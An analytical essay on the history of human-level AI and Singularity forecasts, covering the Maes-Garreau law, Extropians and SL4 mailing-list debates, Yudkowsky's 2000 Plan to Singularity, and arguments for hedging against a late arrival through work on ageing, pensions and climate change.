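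Until human-level AI arrives, events can refute only the forecasts that predicted it too early. If someone said in 1960 that AI would take 300 years, its absence in 2000 could not show that they were wrong, however bad their reasoning was.

AI Impacts avoided this problem by directly comparing forecasts made before and after 2000. It found that both groups placed AI at similar distances from their own time, never differing by more than about 15 percentage points. The only exceptions were the six forecasts from before 1980, which were all shorter than the overall median of thirty years. This would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

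Forecasters who keep saying "about twenty years" as the decades pass may not be responding to evidence at all. But an honest forecaster could also keep giving that answer, because if AI has a constant 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any year, the median wait is twenty years however long people have already waited. Nobody knew the yearly chance, though, and decades of failure are a reason to lower it, so forecasts of the wait should have grown somewhat.

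Another weakness of the collection as a test of the forecasters of the 2000s is that it includes many of them. Muehlhauser attributed 18 of the 65 forecasts to one close group of futurists, many of them regulars on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists. Another 23 came from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. A search that started with machine-learning researchers might have found quite different dates.

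### Forecasters who hoped to be saved

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by moving their minds into computers, and expected the technology to arrive just in time. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and found that every date matched the year in which the forecaster would turn seventy. Maes presented the result in a 1993 talk in Austria, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", but never wrote it up and did not keep the data.

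Kevin Kelly of Wired revived the idea in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium. He proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Kelly made a new chart of Singularity predictions and reported that in half the cases the forecaster expected to live to see the Singularity, assuming a life of 100 years.

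That is much weaker than what Maes had reported. A forty-year-old who lives to 100 has sixty years left, and most forecasts of any kind would fall within that time. Kelly also offered an innocent explanation, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death and so prefer to predict the years before it.

His data were poor as well. The chart listed Bostrom as predicting a Singularity in 2004. That was the earliest year Bostrom's 1998 paper gave for supercomputers to reach the lowest estimate of the brain's speed, and he spread his probability over the whole century and beyond. For Yudkowsky the chart used 2005, the earliest year in his range. For Minsky it used 2070, although he had also said that AI might take anywhere from five to 500 years. A search for the word "Singularity" would also tend to miss people who expected superhuman machines long after their own deaths,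 because they were less likely to use it.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter claim on 55 forecasts for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were scattered evenly over fifty years, about the same share would fall in that range by chance.

Another test is whether older forecasters predict shorter waits. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, a thirty-year-old would put it about fifty years away and a sixty-year-old about twenty, so the correlation between age and waiting time would be close to −1. In the cleaned collection it was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI. It could still hold for mind uploading or the Singularity, which might save a person's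 life more directly, and many people on the mailing lists were predicting dates for those events.

The lists offer only anecdotes, but these fit the law badly. When someone asked the Extropians in October 2001 whether young people expected the Singularity sooner, Clemmensen answered that he was in his fifties and expected it before Yudkowsky, who was 22, did. Leitl said he hoped a benign Singularity would make him immortal, and he expected to die in about sixty years otherwise. Yet he put the most likely date only a little after 2020, about forty years before he would need it. Lias, who wrote that the prospect "scares the hell out of me", gave a similar outer limit of 2050.

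Hope may still have influenced these forecasts. Vinge admitted in 1998 that he had probably been drawn to the subject by a wish for conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". A motive can make a forecaster's word less trustworthy, but it can't show that the calculation is wrong. Someone who discards a hopeful person's forecast also has no particular reason to replace it with a late one.

### The cost of being wrong in public

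Lias avoided naming a year because he thought the Extropians had an important warning to give, and that tying it to a date would make them like preachers who predict the Rapture. Once the date passed, people would stop listening, perhaps just when it mattered most. He thought even "Sometime in the 21st Century" was risky, and recommended saying only that nobody knew when the event would come but that it might well be within our lifetimes. He had private guesses but would not stake his reputation on them.

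As an example of this kind of damage, Leitl quoted a complaint from users of Lisp, a programming language popular in AI. They said early promoters of AI had promised businesses too much, and when expert systems disappointed, people often blamed the companies that sold Lisp.

A year later, Leitl joked that forecasters who chose 2040 or 2050 could escape embarrassment because by then they would be in a home for the elderly or a cryonics flask. Yudkowsky took the joke seriously. He did not want to look foolish either, since it might lose him support for his projects, but he thought that people who could not bear to look foolish would drift towards late dates and then plan for them. He preferred to state his forecast publicly and accept that it might be wrong.

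Lias was asking what to tell the public, while Yudkowsky was asking what to believe and plan for. A forecaster can follow both by keeping a full set of probabilities for planning and publishing only a cautious summary, but then others cannot check or correct the private figures.

Fear of embarrassment can influence published forecasts, but so can the attention a surprising date attracts, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to say so publicly. AI Impacts compared published dates with surveys of similar people, who were asked for their views rather than volunteering them. In about half the comparisons, survey respondents gave later dates, and in the rest the two groups roughly agreed. The typical gap was around a decade. The matching was rough, but the results suggest that public forecasts lean early overall, the opposite of what Yudkowsky feared.

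Lias's policy may have contributed to this. If cautious people keep their estimates to themselves, most of the dates the public hears come from confident people, and when those dates pass, the whole subject looks foolish. In May 2006, a subscriber to SL4 asked Yudkowsky whether someone should warn the public about irresponsible predictions. Yudkowsky answered that popular futurism was in such a bad state that he couldn't repair it without spending his whole life on it.

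### Doubts about the speed of change

In 1998 Hanson tried to get Vinge's idea examined more carefully. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks in September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list.

Hanson objected mainly to the timing. In *Singularity*, a post from the second day, Hanson (1998) accepted that superhuman AI might well appear eventually and that the resulting world might be very hard to imagine. Most thoughtful people would grant that much if they had a billion years in mind. But Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that, and Hanson wanted to see the argument for those dates.

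Vinge had argued that natural selection tests designs slowly, by trying them out in the world, whereas people can imagine what would happen and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. By analogy, machines that ran such simulations faster still would speed up progress again. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and he found two problems with it. Until about a century ago, progress had been speeding up for a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster. Since then computers had become enormously faster, but the growth of the world economy had not sped up much.

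Finney replied that many things affect the rate of progress, and that the world's computers might still be too weak to have a visible effect. He said that in a few decades their total power would exceed that of all human brains. Hanson answered that even if total computing power then set the pace, the economy might double every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge. At that rate, the economy would still become 32 times as large in a decade.

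Hanson also examined the calculation in *Staring into the Singularity*, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in ever shorter periods. He argued that if more thinking about chips shortened the doubling time, the growing number of human chip designers should already have shortened it, and he saw no sign that it had. Yudkowsky said he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument.

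Max More doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make themselves much smarter. A faster mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought that large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

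Hanson and More mostly questioned what would happen after human-level AI arrived, and More said he had no doubt it would arrive at some point. Their arguments therefore push back the date of the Singularity but barely change the date of human-level AI. This makes little difference to Kurzweil's forecast, which already allowed sixteen years between the two, but it could make a great deal of difference to Yudkowsky's, which allowed weeks.

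Vinge noticed that the discussion had neglected the more common doubt, that human-level AI might never arrive, so he made the case himself. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining that human-level AI had been impossible all along because of "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Even if hardware power doubled at a steady rate, software would improve by only the same small amount each year, and every attempt at a very complex system would fail.

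Vinge did not claim this was true, but he named signs to watch for. If programmers went on treating large systems as conventional engineering, in which the designer specifies exactly what the program does, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they gave up some predictability for methods that resembled biology, the Singularity was probably coming. When he ranked the possible outcomes that September, he put a very hard takeoff first and no Singularity second. This unusual forecast places much of the probability on a sudden early change and much of the rest on the Singularity never happening, so a single date in the middle would misrepresent it.

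### What the doubts do to a forecast

Most of these arguments are about how little forecasters know, so they support a wider range of dates. Armstrong and Sotala accordingly recommended dramatically increasing the uncertainty of any AI timeline. In *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), a blog exchange about transhumanists' expectations, one participant likewise asked for "very wide error bars" because people tend to make theirs too narrow.

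Widening a near forecast can greatly raise the chance it gives to a late arrival, even if the median stays the same. Suppose someone in 2001 has a median of 2015 and gives a 5 per cent chance of arrival after 2020. They then read about the failures of AI forecasting, keep the median, and spread the later half of the probability evenly over the fifty years from 2015 to 2065. The chance of arrival after 2020 rises from 5 per cent to 45 per cent.

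A smaller set of arguments also moves the median later. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this biases experts' dates by decades. The gap between public statements and surveys also favours a later date, as do decades of failed attempts, to the extent that those attempts were serious. Hanson's and More's objections favour a later date for the Singularity, but hardly affect the date for human-level AI. Suspicions about a forecaster's hopes or reputation give little reason to move the date either way.

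A wider spread of possible dates weakens the case for confident scepticism just as much. If experts can't predict when human-level AI will arrive, they can't rule it out for the next twenty years either. The 41 per cent at AI@50 who answered "Never" had no better forecasting record to rely on than the people who said 2010.

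## The argument for planning around an early date

People can expect the Singularity soon without planning their lives around it. Clemmensen, who expected it in 2006, told the Extropians in October 2001 that he and his wife were still saving to retire in about 2015 and to send their daughter to college in 2008. Saving was a cheap hedge, because they would need the money if his forecast was wrong, and money would be meaningless if it was right.

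Yudkowsky wanted people to take early dates more seriously than that. In a long strategy document of 2000, and again on the Extropians list in October 2001, he argued that they should judge their projects by whether there was time to finish them. He never set out the case as a single argument, but it comes down to four premises:

- Nearly all the probability of a Singularity lies before 2020.
- Work that matures after the Singularity achieves nothing.
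- Delay gives war or some other disaster more time to come first.
- A small research project can bring the date forward, and mass politics cannot.

Yudkowsky concluded that a Singularity in 2050 was not worth planning for even on a "targets of opportunity" basis, which would mean preparing only when a good chance came up.

### A deadline set by nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed to complete a seed AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005. These dates were his estimate of the deadline for finishing before molecular nanotechnology (machinery that would build things atom by atom) arrived, not the dates he thought most likely. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone, and thought the world would end this way if nobody intervened.

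To find the deadline, he estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. His median for nanotechnology was 2012, with a 65 per cent chance of arrival between 2007 and 2015 and a 95 per cent chance between 2002 and 2020. Recent news had made him think the median might be 2010 or earlier.

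If the median arrival date for nanotechnology was 2012, an AI finished in 2010 had a better than even chance of arriving first, while one finished in 2020 had at most one chance in twenty. To arrive first, AI's builders therefore had to finish about ten years sooner, which he thought was plausible because AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up. Uploading would have had to arrive about thirty years sooner, which he considered basically impossible.

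He also described a general rule for choosing between actions, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability under each action, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a Singularity, while another has chances of 20 and 45 per cent. If a Singularity is worth 1, the war is worth −*L*, and anything else is worth 0, the first action is worth 0.5 − 0.3*L* and the second 0.45 − 0.2*L*. The second is better if *L* is greater than 0.5, which means that the war would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good. Anyone who believes this should accept a smaller chance of the Singularity to make the war less likely.

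Yudkowsky said he never did this arithmetic, and that getting the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten was enough. Still, he drew the lesson that the value of an effort depends on how much it changes the probabilities, not on how large they were to begin with.

### Ten years to a seed AI

In October 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) posted a "hoped-for timeline" in *>H*. Little would happen until July 2007, when his future institute would borrow a day of the world's spare computing power and announce that it was testing an AI. In the Plan, he later dropped the idea of running the AI across the internet, mainly because it would be a tempting target for regulation and protest.

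Yudkowsky now thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build, so he wanted to create an industry that would do most of the work. Volunteers would develop two open-source tools, a programming language called Flare and an AI architecture called Aicore. Businesses would adopt them because they made software cheaper to write and debug. As the tools improved, they would learn to understand and optimise their own code. A research team would then turn the best version into a seed AI and run it, if necessary on a supercomputer rented for a few days at a cost of "a couple of million bucks".

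He hoped to release the first version of Flare within a year and to have an AI that "does something cool" in two to three years. Businesses could start using it about a year after that. He did not expect many users for the first four years, which left six years for everything else, including the seed AI. He wanted about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for at least three years.

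He called all the development times wild guesses. The six-year figure has even less support, because he got it by subtracting the first four years from his ten-year deadline rather than by estimating how long the remaining work would take. He thought detailed schedules for the later stages were pointless because no current decision depended on them.

The deadline did affect other decisions. A US patent lasts twenty years, so if somebody patented an algorithm that any mind would need, the patent would outlast the deadline. Even a five-year patent would have been too long. He therefore wanted licence terms that let the project use any invention built on its code. If those failed, anonymous programmers overseas could write the parts that American law prohibited.

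He took a similar view of governments. He wanted his supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, to evade it if it passed, and to move the project to Australia or China if necessary. He thought perhaps they should reach the Singularity without it ever becoming a public issue, if they could. Someone who expected AI in 2050 would have had decades to persuade voters and legislators, and much less reason to avoid them.

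Despite the deadline, he criticised plans that relied on sixteen-hour days, because they wore people out and left nothing in reserve when something went wrong.

#### The fallbacks

The Plan also covered what to do if nanotechnology came first. Yudkowsky suggested designing space survival stations in advance, so that some people would outlive a war. He thought the most effective preparation was to design a seed AI for the far faster computers that nanotechnology would make possible. A nuclear war might set civilisation back by ten or fifty years, so he proposed storing AI research where it was likely to survive, perhaps in Australia. He argued that a small action now was worth taking if it could make a big difference "the next time around".

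He needed another fallback once the Singularity Institute existed. By then he believed that a private team might build a seed AI directly, with fewer resources than he had expected. He wrote in a note added to the Plan that much of it was obsolete, but that it would still be a valid fallback if seed AI turned out to be harder than he then thought.

That fallback, the industry plan, needed about ten years. If the private team had worked until 2005 and then given up, the fallback would have produced an AI in about 2015, five years after the deadline. It would have helped only if nanotechnology was late as well.

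### The 2008 exercise

In October 2001 Steve Nichols told the Extropians that he intended to stand for the UK parliament, and in *Posthuman Politics* (Nichols, 2001) he urged others to stand in their own areas on a "posthuman" ticket. Yudkowsky replied that there was no time for this. He said that movements needing majority support, such as the American Revolution and Martin Luther King's, had sometimes succeeded, but they took billions of dollars, a core of activists who gave their whole lives to the cause, and a generation of groundwork. A research project might also need serious money and serious people, but it did not have to win over most of a country.

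He admitted that Nichols's ideas might look less silly to someone with a fifty-year or, "ha ha", a hundred-year outlook. He then suggested pretending, as a mental exercise, that everything you do with your life must be finished by 2008 to do any good.

Stephan Bugaj answered that this would make people as short-sighted as those who had caused many of the world's problems. He said that about six and a quarter years were left, and that it would take that long just to get a small group of leaders to agree on a working platform. He thought Webmind, an AI project, had failed more because its leaders could not agree than because it ran out of money. He also warned that radical movements promise too much, especially about dates, and lose their followers when they fail to deliver. He preferred a plan with short-, medium- and long-term parts.

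Samantha Atkins thought that people and societies, as well as technology, would have to change a great deal to get humanity past its current dangers. But she considered it worthwhile to act as if the date were 2008. Someone who did so might do their best work even if the date was wrong, and would have to work out clearly what they wanted to achieve. They could then decide how much of it to give up to finish sooner.

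Spike Jones, who expected a hard takeoff in about fifty years, asked whether there was a word for people who made no plans more than eight or ten years ahead. Yudkowsky, exasperated, told everyone to repeat after him that knowing how to plan for an eight-year cutoff "does not mean that I am restricted to planning" for one. Jones accepted this, but said he had changed his mind about the Singularity about twenty times and was "as baffled now as ever".

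In an earlier, fuller answer to Bugaj, Yudkowsky said he wanted people to practise working under a tight limit by pretending that every month of groundwork came out of a fixed budget. He had not said that his own horizon stopped at 2008. He thought six years seemed short only to people used to thinking they had fifty. He accepted that the groundwork might take longer than the time available, in which case they would fail. He blamed the world's problems on people who could not think more than a few years ahead, which he distinguished from choosing to concentrate on the near future.

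This is a good answer to the charge of short-sightedness. Treating 2008 as the limit is a useful exercise whatever the true date, because it can show which preparations are necessary and which are merely habit. Yudkowsky could also plan for a Singularity in 2020 and imagine one delayed until 2030 or 2040, although he thought such a delay very improbable.

But the answer did not commit him to doing anything about those later dates. In his reply to Jones he called planning for beyond 2030 "pretty silly", except in the case of a nuclear war or a revolt against technology. Two days later he dismissed 2050 altogether. By then he was telling people to ignore later dates, as well as asking them to practise with an early one.

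### Which premises survive a late date

The premise that AI would almost certainly arrive before 2020 fails if the date is wrong, and it was much too confident even in 2001. The other three premises can still hold if AI comes late, though they may then support different work.

#### Work that matures too late

A political movement that started in 2001 and needed twenty-five years to mature would have had, on Yudkowsky's figures, at most a 5 per cent chance of maturing before the Singularity. Someone whose median was 2015, with the remaining half of the probability spread evenly from then to 2065, would have put the chance at 39 per cent. Both could agree that the movement would be useless if it matured too late and still disagree about whether to start it.

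The value of work finished after human-level AI arrives depends more on the speed of the change than on its date. In a hard takeoff that lasts hours, an unfinished political movement probably would not matter. But if sixteen years separated human-level AI from the Singularity, as Kurzweil expected, people would have plenty of time to use institutions that matured after the first human-level machine. Some work is also useful before it is complete. A movement that had persuaded a tenth of the public by 2015 might already have influenced a law.

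#### The risk of delay

Clemmensen made the argument about delay most directly, telling Atkins that humanity had some chance of destroying itself on any given day before the Singularity, so people should minimise the number of such days. He thought that both Atkins's efforts at social change and Yudkowsky's efforts to make an AI friendly were misdirected, because humans could not analyse a superintelligence well enough to influence its morals. He was working on a very fast router for the core of the internet.

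If the risk of self-destruction is 1 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of self-destruction before the Singularity is about 8 per cent if the Singularity is eight years away and about 39 per cent if it is fifty years away. So the premise still holds if the Singularity comes late, and the danger is greater.

However, a late date also strengthens the case for reducing the danger itself. If diplomats and campaigners could halve the yearly risk, they would lower the chance of disaster by about 4 percentage points over eight years and 17 over fifty. Bringing the Singularity forward by one year would lower it by only about 1 point if the Singularity were eight years away, and 0.6 if it were fifty years away. Treaties and political movements are slow, but over fifty years they have time to work. Someone who worries about delay and expects a late Singularity therefore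 has a strong reason to do the kind of work that Yudkowsky told Nichols there was no time for.

Yudkowsky's argument in the Plan was more specific, because he thought most of the danger would arrive with nanotechnology around 2010. That deadline could be wrong even if the general point about delay was right, and by 2020 nobody had built the machines he feared.

#### What a small project can do

Yudkowsky was right that a research team does not need to persuade a majority, but this doesn't show that the team can move the date by much. In 2000 he had argued that a private effort would probably be too slow and that building AI would take a whole industry. By April 2001 he thought a private team might be enough. If AI was as hard as he first believed, there was reason to doubt both that it would arrive early and that a small project could do much to change the date.

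In his own forecast, all the work of the institute and its allies brought the end of his range forward by only five years, from 2025 to 2020. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, that would reduce the total risk by at most about 5 percentage points. This would be an excellent result for a small organisation, but much less than the difference between survival and extinction that the Plan described.

Bugaj's objections weaken the contrast between technical and political projects. He used Webmind to suggest that even a small technical group could spend years failing to agree. He also pointed out that small groups of activists start most mass movements before the rest of the population joins, so a political project can begin with few people too. Yudkowsky's better point was that the later stages of such a movement are slow, so the argument again depends on when human-level AI arrives.

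#### The late world he left out

Even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were right, they would not be enough to support his conclusion about 2050. By his own rule in the Plan, a future with a 5 per cent chance deserves some effort if a little preparation for it would make a large enough difference. Whether it would depends on how quickly the returns to effort diminish. He had applied this reasoning to nuclear war when he proposed storing AI research for the survivors.

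He did not apply it to 2050 because he hardly believed in an ordinary late Singularity. "If it happens in 2050, it doesn't happen", he wrote. He did think about catastrophes that might delay it, enough to wish he could move to Australia. He left out the possibility that no such catastrophe would occur and AI would simply be harder than he thought, which was the situation in 2020.

### Yudkowsky's disavowal

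Yudkowsky later rejected all of his early work. On his personal website, he told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, and added, "I do not share his opinions." On another page, he described everything dated 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". Either cutoff covers both the Plan and the October 2001 thread.

Given the disavowal, nobody should cite the Plan as his considered view. But the disavowal doesn't refute the argument, because he did not explain which premises he had given up.

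In *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky recalled realising in 2001 that alignment, the work of giving an AI goals that are safe for people, might be necessary. He told the institute's main funder, who had been paying it to press ahead with building AI. His view was already changing during the October thread, where Clemmensen criticised his work on friendliness.

The possibility that a badly designed AI could kill everyone undermines the case for speed, whatever the date. The Plan had said that people could not afford to be picky about what kind of Singularity they got, since almost any kind was better than a nanotechnological war. But an extra year of safety work could make a disastrous AI less likely, even though it would prolong exposure to other dangers. If those dangers carry a 1 per cent risk each year, waiting is better when a year of work lowers the chance of a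 disastrous AI by 2 percentage points, but not when it lowers that chance by only half a point.

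## Arguments for also preparing for a late arrival

Other people in the same circles wanted to put some effort into preparing for a world where AI came late or never came. They worried about different things, from their own old age to the survival of civilisation, and they tended to mix three claims:

- AI will arrive late.
- Nobody knows when AI will arrive.
- Being unprepared for a late arrival would do too much harm.

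A person can prepare for a late arrival without expecting one. Someone who gives it only a 5 per cent chance may still prepare if doing so takes few resources and being unprepared would do great harm. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason, although few of them expect a fire. Someone who is sure that AI will arrive in 2060 is not hedging by planning for 2060, because that is their main forecast.

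### Living long enough to see it

In July 2001 the Extropians discussed how to win support for research on ageing. One participant, a 28-year-old who signed as Reason, expected to die of old age unless many people did a lot of work to prevent it, and did not think the Singularity would come soon enough to save everyone.

Mike Lorrey (2001), in *life extension advocacy plans (fear of Tithonus)*, thought that most people in their early thirties would live to see "practical immortality". He was 33 and expected to live until at least 2058 without much medical help. He still saw a use for cryonics. Older people needed it to reach a time when doctors could cure them, while for the young it was "simply an insurance policy", a hedge against a late arrival that he did not expect.

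Yudkowsky went further that evening, telling anyone under forty that they had "essentially" a "cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age, though they might still die in an accident or of an early heart attack. He worried only about his grandparents. Max, a subscriber who quoted the message the next day, had grandparents in their seventies and feared they would not live long enough. Even Yudkowsky's date might be too late for them, so two members of a family could share a forecast and still need quite different preparations.

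Reason found the guarantee implausible and asked for arguments with numbers. Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, pointed to the graphs on Kurzweil's website and to news of a method for sequencing a person's whole DNA in about two hours. He considered the graphs conservative because recent progress had been faster than they projected. Reason answered that faster sequencing produces raw data faster but does not speed up the work of interpreting it.

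Yudkowsky did not want to rely on graphs at all. He wrote that if the numbers had enough slack to prove anything, mathematical projection was the wrong method. He relied instead on his feel for the technologies, from which he judged that "almost all of the race has already been run". He thought a setback might delay the Singularity until 2020, but he gave no real probability to 2030. Nobody else could check this feel for the technologies the way Reason could check Atkins's evidence and find a weakness in it.

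The guarantee was also weaker than it sounded, because Yudkowsky expected the coming technologies either to save people or to kill them before 2030. If a disaster had killed everyone in 2015, nobody would have died of old age and the guarantee would have held.

#### Reason's case for working on ageing

Reason (2001), in *life extension advocacy plans*, based the argument on futurists' poor record. Broad predictions, such as "someone will one day build a Channel tunnel", are fairly safe. A prediction that medicine will defeat ageing in time for people now alive has to be right about both the technology and the date. Reason called relying on such a prediction an "enormous risk", even for someone who found the analysis of the Singularity convincing.

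This argument holds even if the main forecast is early, as long as the date is uncertain. A person aged 39 in 2001 would turn 80 in 2042. On the widened forecast used earlier, with half the probability spread from 2015 to 2065, the chance of a Singularity after 2042 would be 23 per cent. Reason would turn 80 in 2053, and the chance of a Singularity after that year would be 12 per cent. Both chances are far too high to treat a Singularity by age 80 as guaranteed.

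Reason also called any risk of ceasing to exist "unacceptable". Yudkowsky objected that some risks are worth taking because they reduce other risks, and that a person who refuses every risk cannot choose between large and small ones. Reason more or less accepted this, and aimed to bring the total risk as close to zero as resources allowed, starting with ageing and dealing with the rest later. Reason imagined eventually becoming a collection of computers scattered through the outer solar system, though a nearby supernova might still destroy them.

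Yudkowsky's objection shows why it is not enough to argue from how bad it would be to be wrong. If death is unacceptable from any cause, that argument justifies devoting everything one has to preventing ageing, but equally to preventing war or badly designed AI. Ranking them requires knowing how likely each is to cause death and how much one's own work would reduce that risk. A 28-year-old is very unlikely to die of old age within twenty years, so if Yudkowsky was right about the dangers of the next decade, ageing belonged near the bottom of the list. Putting it first made sense only for someone who took seriously the chance of reaching old age in a fairly ordinary world.

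Reason described the choice as one between sitting back and doing something. This was unfair to Yudkowsky, who was trying to build an AI that he expected to solve ageing and much else. They disagreed about which work to do. In *Medical news*, Reason warned that religious and anti-technology groups might get Western governments to delay treatments for ageing by a couple of decades, and wanted loud campaigning aimed at the general public. Yudkowsky said in October that there was no time for this kind of slow political work.

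Leitl, who was almost 35, agreed with Reason that the chances of dying of old age were high. He was thinking about eating less or exercising more, but found it hard to stay disciplined while working. He also warned that early users of new treatments could get hurt. Yet his own forecast was that human-level AI would most likely arrive when he was in his mid-fifties. He didn't explain how he reconciled the two views. He may have doubted that the AI would help him, in which case working on ageing was a hedge against an unfriendly AI as well as a late one.

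### Waiting for a rescue

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), a February 2002 dialogue on Kurzweil's website, More complained that many advocates of very long lives apparently neither exercised nor ate well. They were counting on medicine to cure ageing before they died. He called people who waited like this "Passive Singularitarians", and feared that the idea of a Singularity would attract people who wanted salvation. He thought the danger was greatest when they believed that the Singularity would come at a specific time, and as the inevitable result of other people's work.

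More placed the Singularity no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century, when he would be in his eighties or nineties. He found Kurzweil's trends persuasive, but thought that slow changes in how people and organisations work might delay the result by two years or by twenty, and he had no way to calculate which. His case for looking after oneself therefore rested on both a later date and uncertainty about it, though exercise takes little enough time and effort to make sense for someone who expects an earlier date too.

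Kurzweil said he shared More's "antipathy toward passive singularitarianism", because technology might go badly wrong on the way. He also put more effort into his health than the people More had in mind. According to UConn Health, he and many other believers in the Singularity took large numbers of vitamins and followed very strict diets. For Kurzweil this was hardly a hedge against a late arrival, because he needed an unusually long life even if his forecast was exactly right. He was born in 1948 and would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045.

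Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil encouraged passivity all the same. In June 2002 Ben Goertzel suggested on SL4 that Kurzweil was partly trying to nudge the Singularity in a better direction. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) answered that Kurzweil believed "in the inevitability of his curves, not in activism". Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil avoided saying that people could improve the chances of a good Singularity because this would imply that it might go badly or fail to happen if they didn't act. He wanted Kurzweil to ask students to enter relevant professions, or at least to give some money to research on modelling the brain.

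The complaint was partly fair. Four months earlier Kurzweil had told More that halting technological progress was "essentially impossible", and that obstacles were like stones in a river that progress flows around. But a person who is sure that a technology will arrive can still work to make it safer, and Kurzweil did not think everything about the Singularity was inevitable, since he had also warned that it could have disturbing results.

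More and Yudkowsky predicted dates decades apart, but both opposed waiting. People become passive when they think their actions will make no difference, and they can think this whatever date they expect. Someone who expects AI in 2010 may work hard to influence it, while someone who expects it in 2100 may leave it to later generations. So More's warning is a reason to act, but it does not settle how to divide effort between early and late dates.

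#### Pensions

More thought the date of the Singularity should affect how people use their money. He told Kurzweil that most people would find the gap between the two men's forecasts trivial, but that it mattered whether 25 years were left or 50. Someone who expected a long wait should save heavily and let the returns compound, while someone who expected a short one might spend almost everything. A forty-year-old in 2002 would be at about retirement age if the Singularity came in 25 years, but would need to pay for 25 years of retirement if it took 50.

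In *Planning for the End of the Era*, Joshua Fox (2011) found that believers in the Singularity drew opposite conclusions about saving. Those who expected steadily accelerating growth could argue for investing as much as possible, or for not bothering because everyone would soon be rich. Those who expected an intelligence explosion thought a pension would hardly matter, whether the explosion went well or badly. But people who live longer might need larger savings than usual.

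Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, reported that its employees had no retirement savings plan and took this as a sign that they acted on their beliefs. Fox may have been right, but small charities often lack pension plans for unrelated reasons.

He also recalled advice that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave at the institute's 2007 Singularity Summit. Thiel recommended investments that would do well in either a very good or a very bad future, such as insurance companies, which profit in good times and which governments have to rescue in bad ones. But when the US government rescued the insurer AIG in September 2008, it took almost 80 per cent of the company, and shareholders lost most of their money. Thiel was also preparing for extremes, while a late Singularity might well mean several more decades that are neither very good nor very bad.

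Fox suggested dividing money between ordinary investments, a range of new technology companies, and donations to research that might improve humanity's long-term future. The ordinary investments were partly a safeguard in case "all this transhumanism stuff is poppycock", so his portfolio allowed for the whole theory being wrong, as well as the date.

### Problems that would not wait

The science fiction writer Karl Schroeder, in *No time for the singularity*, argued that climate change made the date of the Singularity irrelevant. He assumed for the sake of argument that computers would surpass human intelligence within about 25 years and rapidly become almost godlike. He thought this would be too late, because people had about ten years to solve climate change before the damage became irreversible, and they would have to use existing technology, such as wind power. He advised other science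 fiction writers to forget the Singularity even if it was real.

Schroeder argued that AI would arrive after the climate deadline, so his conclusion did not depend on uncertainty about when it would arrive. Yudkowsky had responded to his own nanotechnology deadline by trying to build AI sooner, whereas Schroeder wanted people to work on the climate directly.

Schroeder's argument fails for anyone confident that AI will arrive within ten years. He may also have exaggerated how much damage would be beyond repair. Removing carbon dioxide from the air takes a great deal of energy but does not break the laws of thermodynamics, and a superintelligence might do it cheaply. Bringing back extinct species or a melted ice sheet would be much harder.

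The case for cutting emissions is stronger if it rests on the harm warming would do if AI arrived late. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as a permanent cut of 5 to 20 per cent in consumption per person. It put the cost of avoiding the worst effects at about 1 per cent of world output a year. If an early AI would repair all the damage at no cost, and cutting emissions would otherwise prevent all of it, then cutting emissions is worthwhile when the chance of AI arriving too late is more than 5 per cent on the higher estimate of the damage, or 20 per cent on the lower one.

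In 2001 Yudkowsky gave about 5 per cent to all dates after 2020, so a person with his forecast would have been at or below the break-even point. The typical participant at AGI-09 gave a 50 per cent chance that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2040, and would have been far above it. The break-even calculation leaves out that an early AI might not repair all the damage, which strengthens the case for cutting emissions, and that the cuts would not prevent all of it, which weakens the case.

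In *Open the Future*, the futurist Jamais Cascio (2004) argued more generally against leaving public problems to the Singularity. He complained that its enthusiasts and opponents both treated people as powerless, and wrote that "the future doesn't just happen to us". In April 2000 he had debated Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who wanted an international regime to control dangerous technologies. Cascio thought controls would drive the work underground, and proposed giving everyone access to information about new technologies so that millions of people could look for flaws and build defences.

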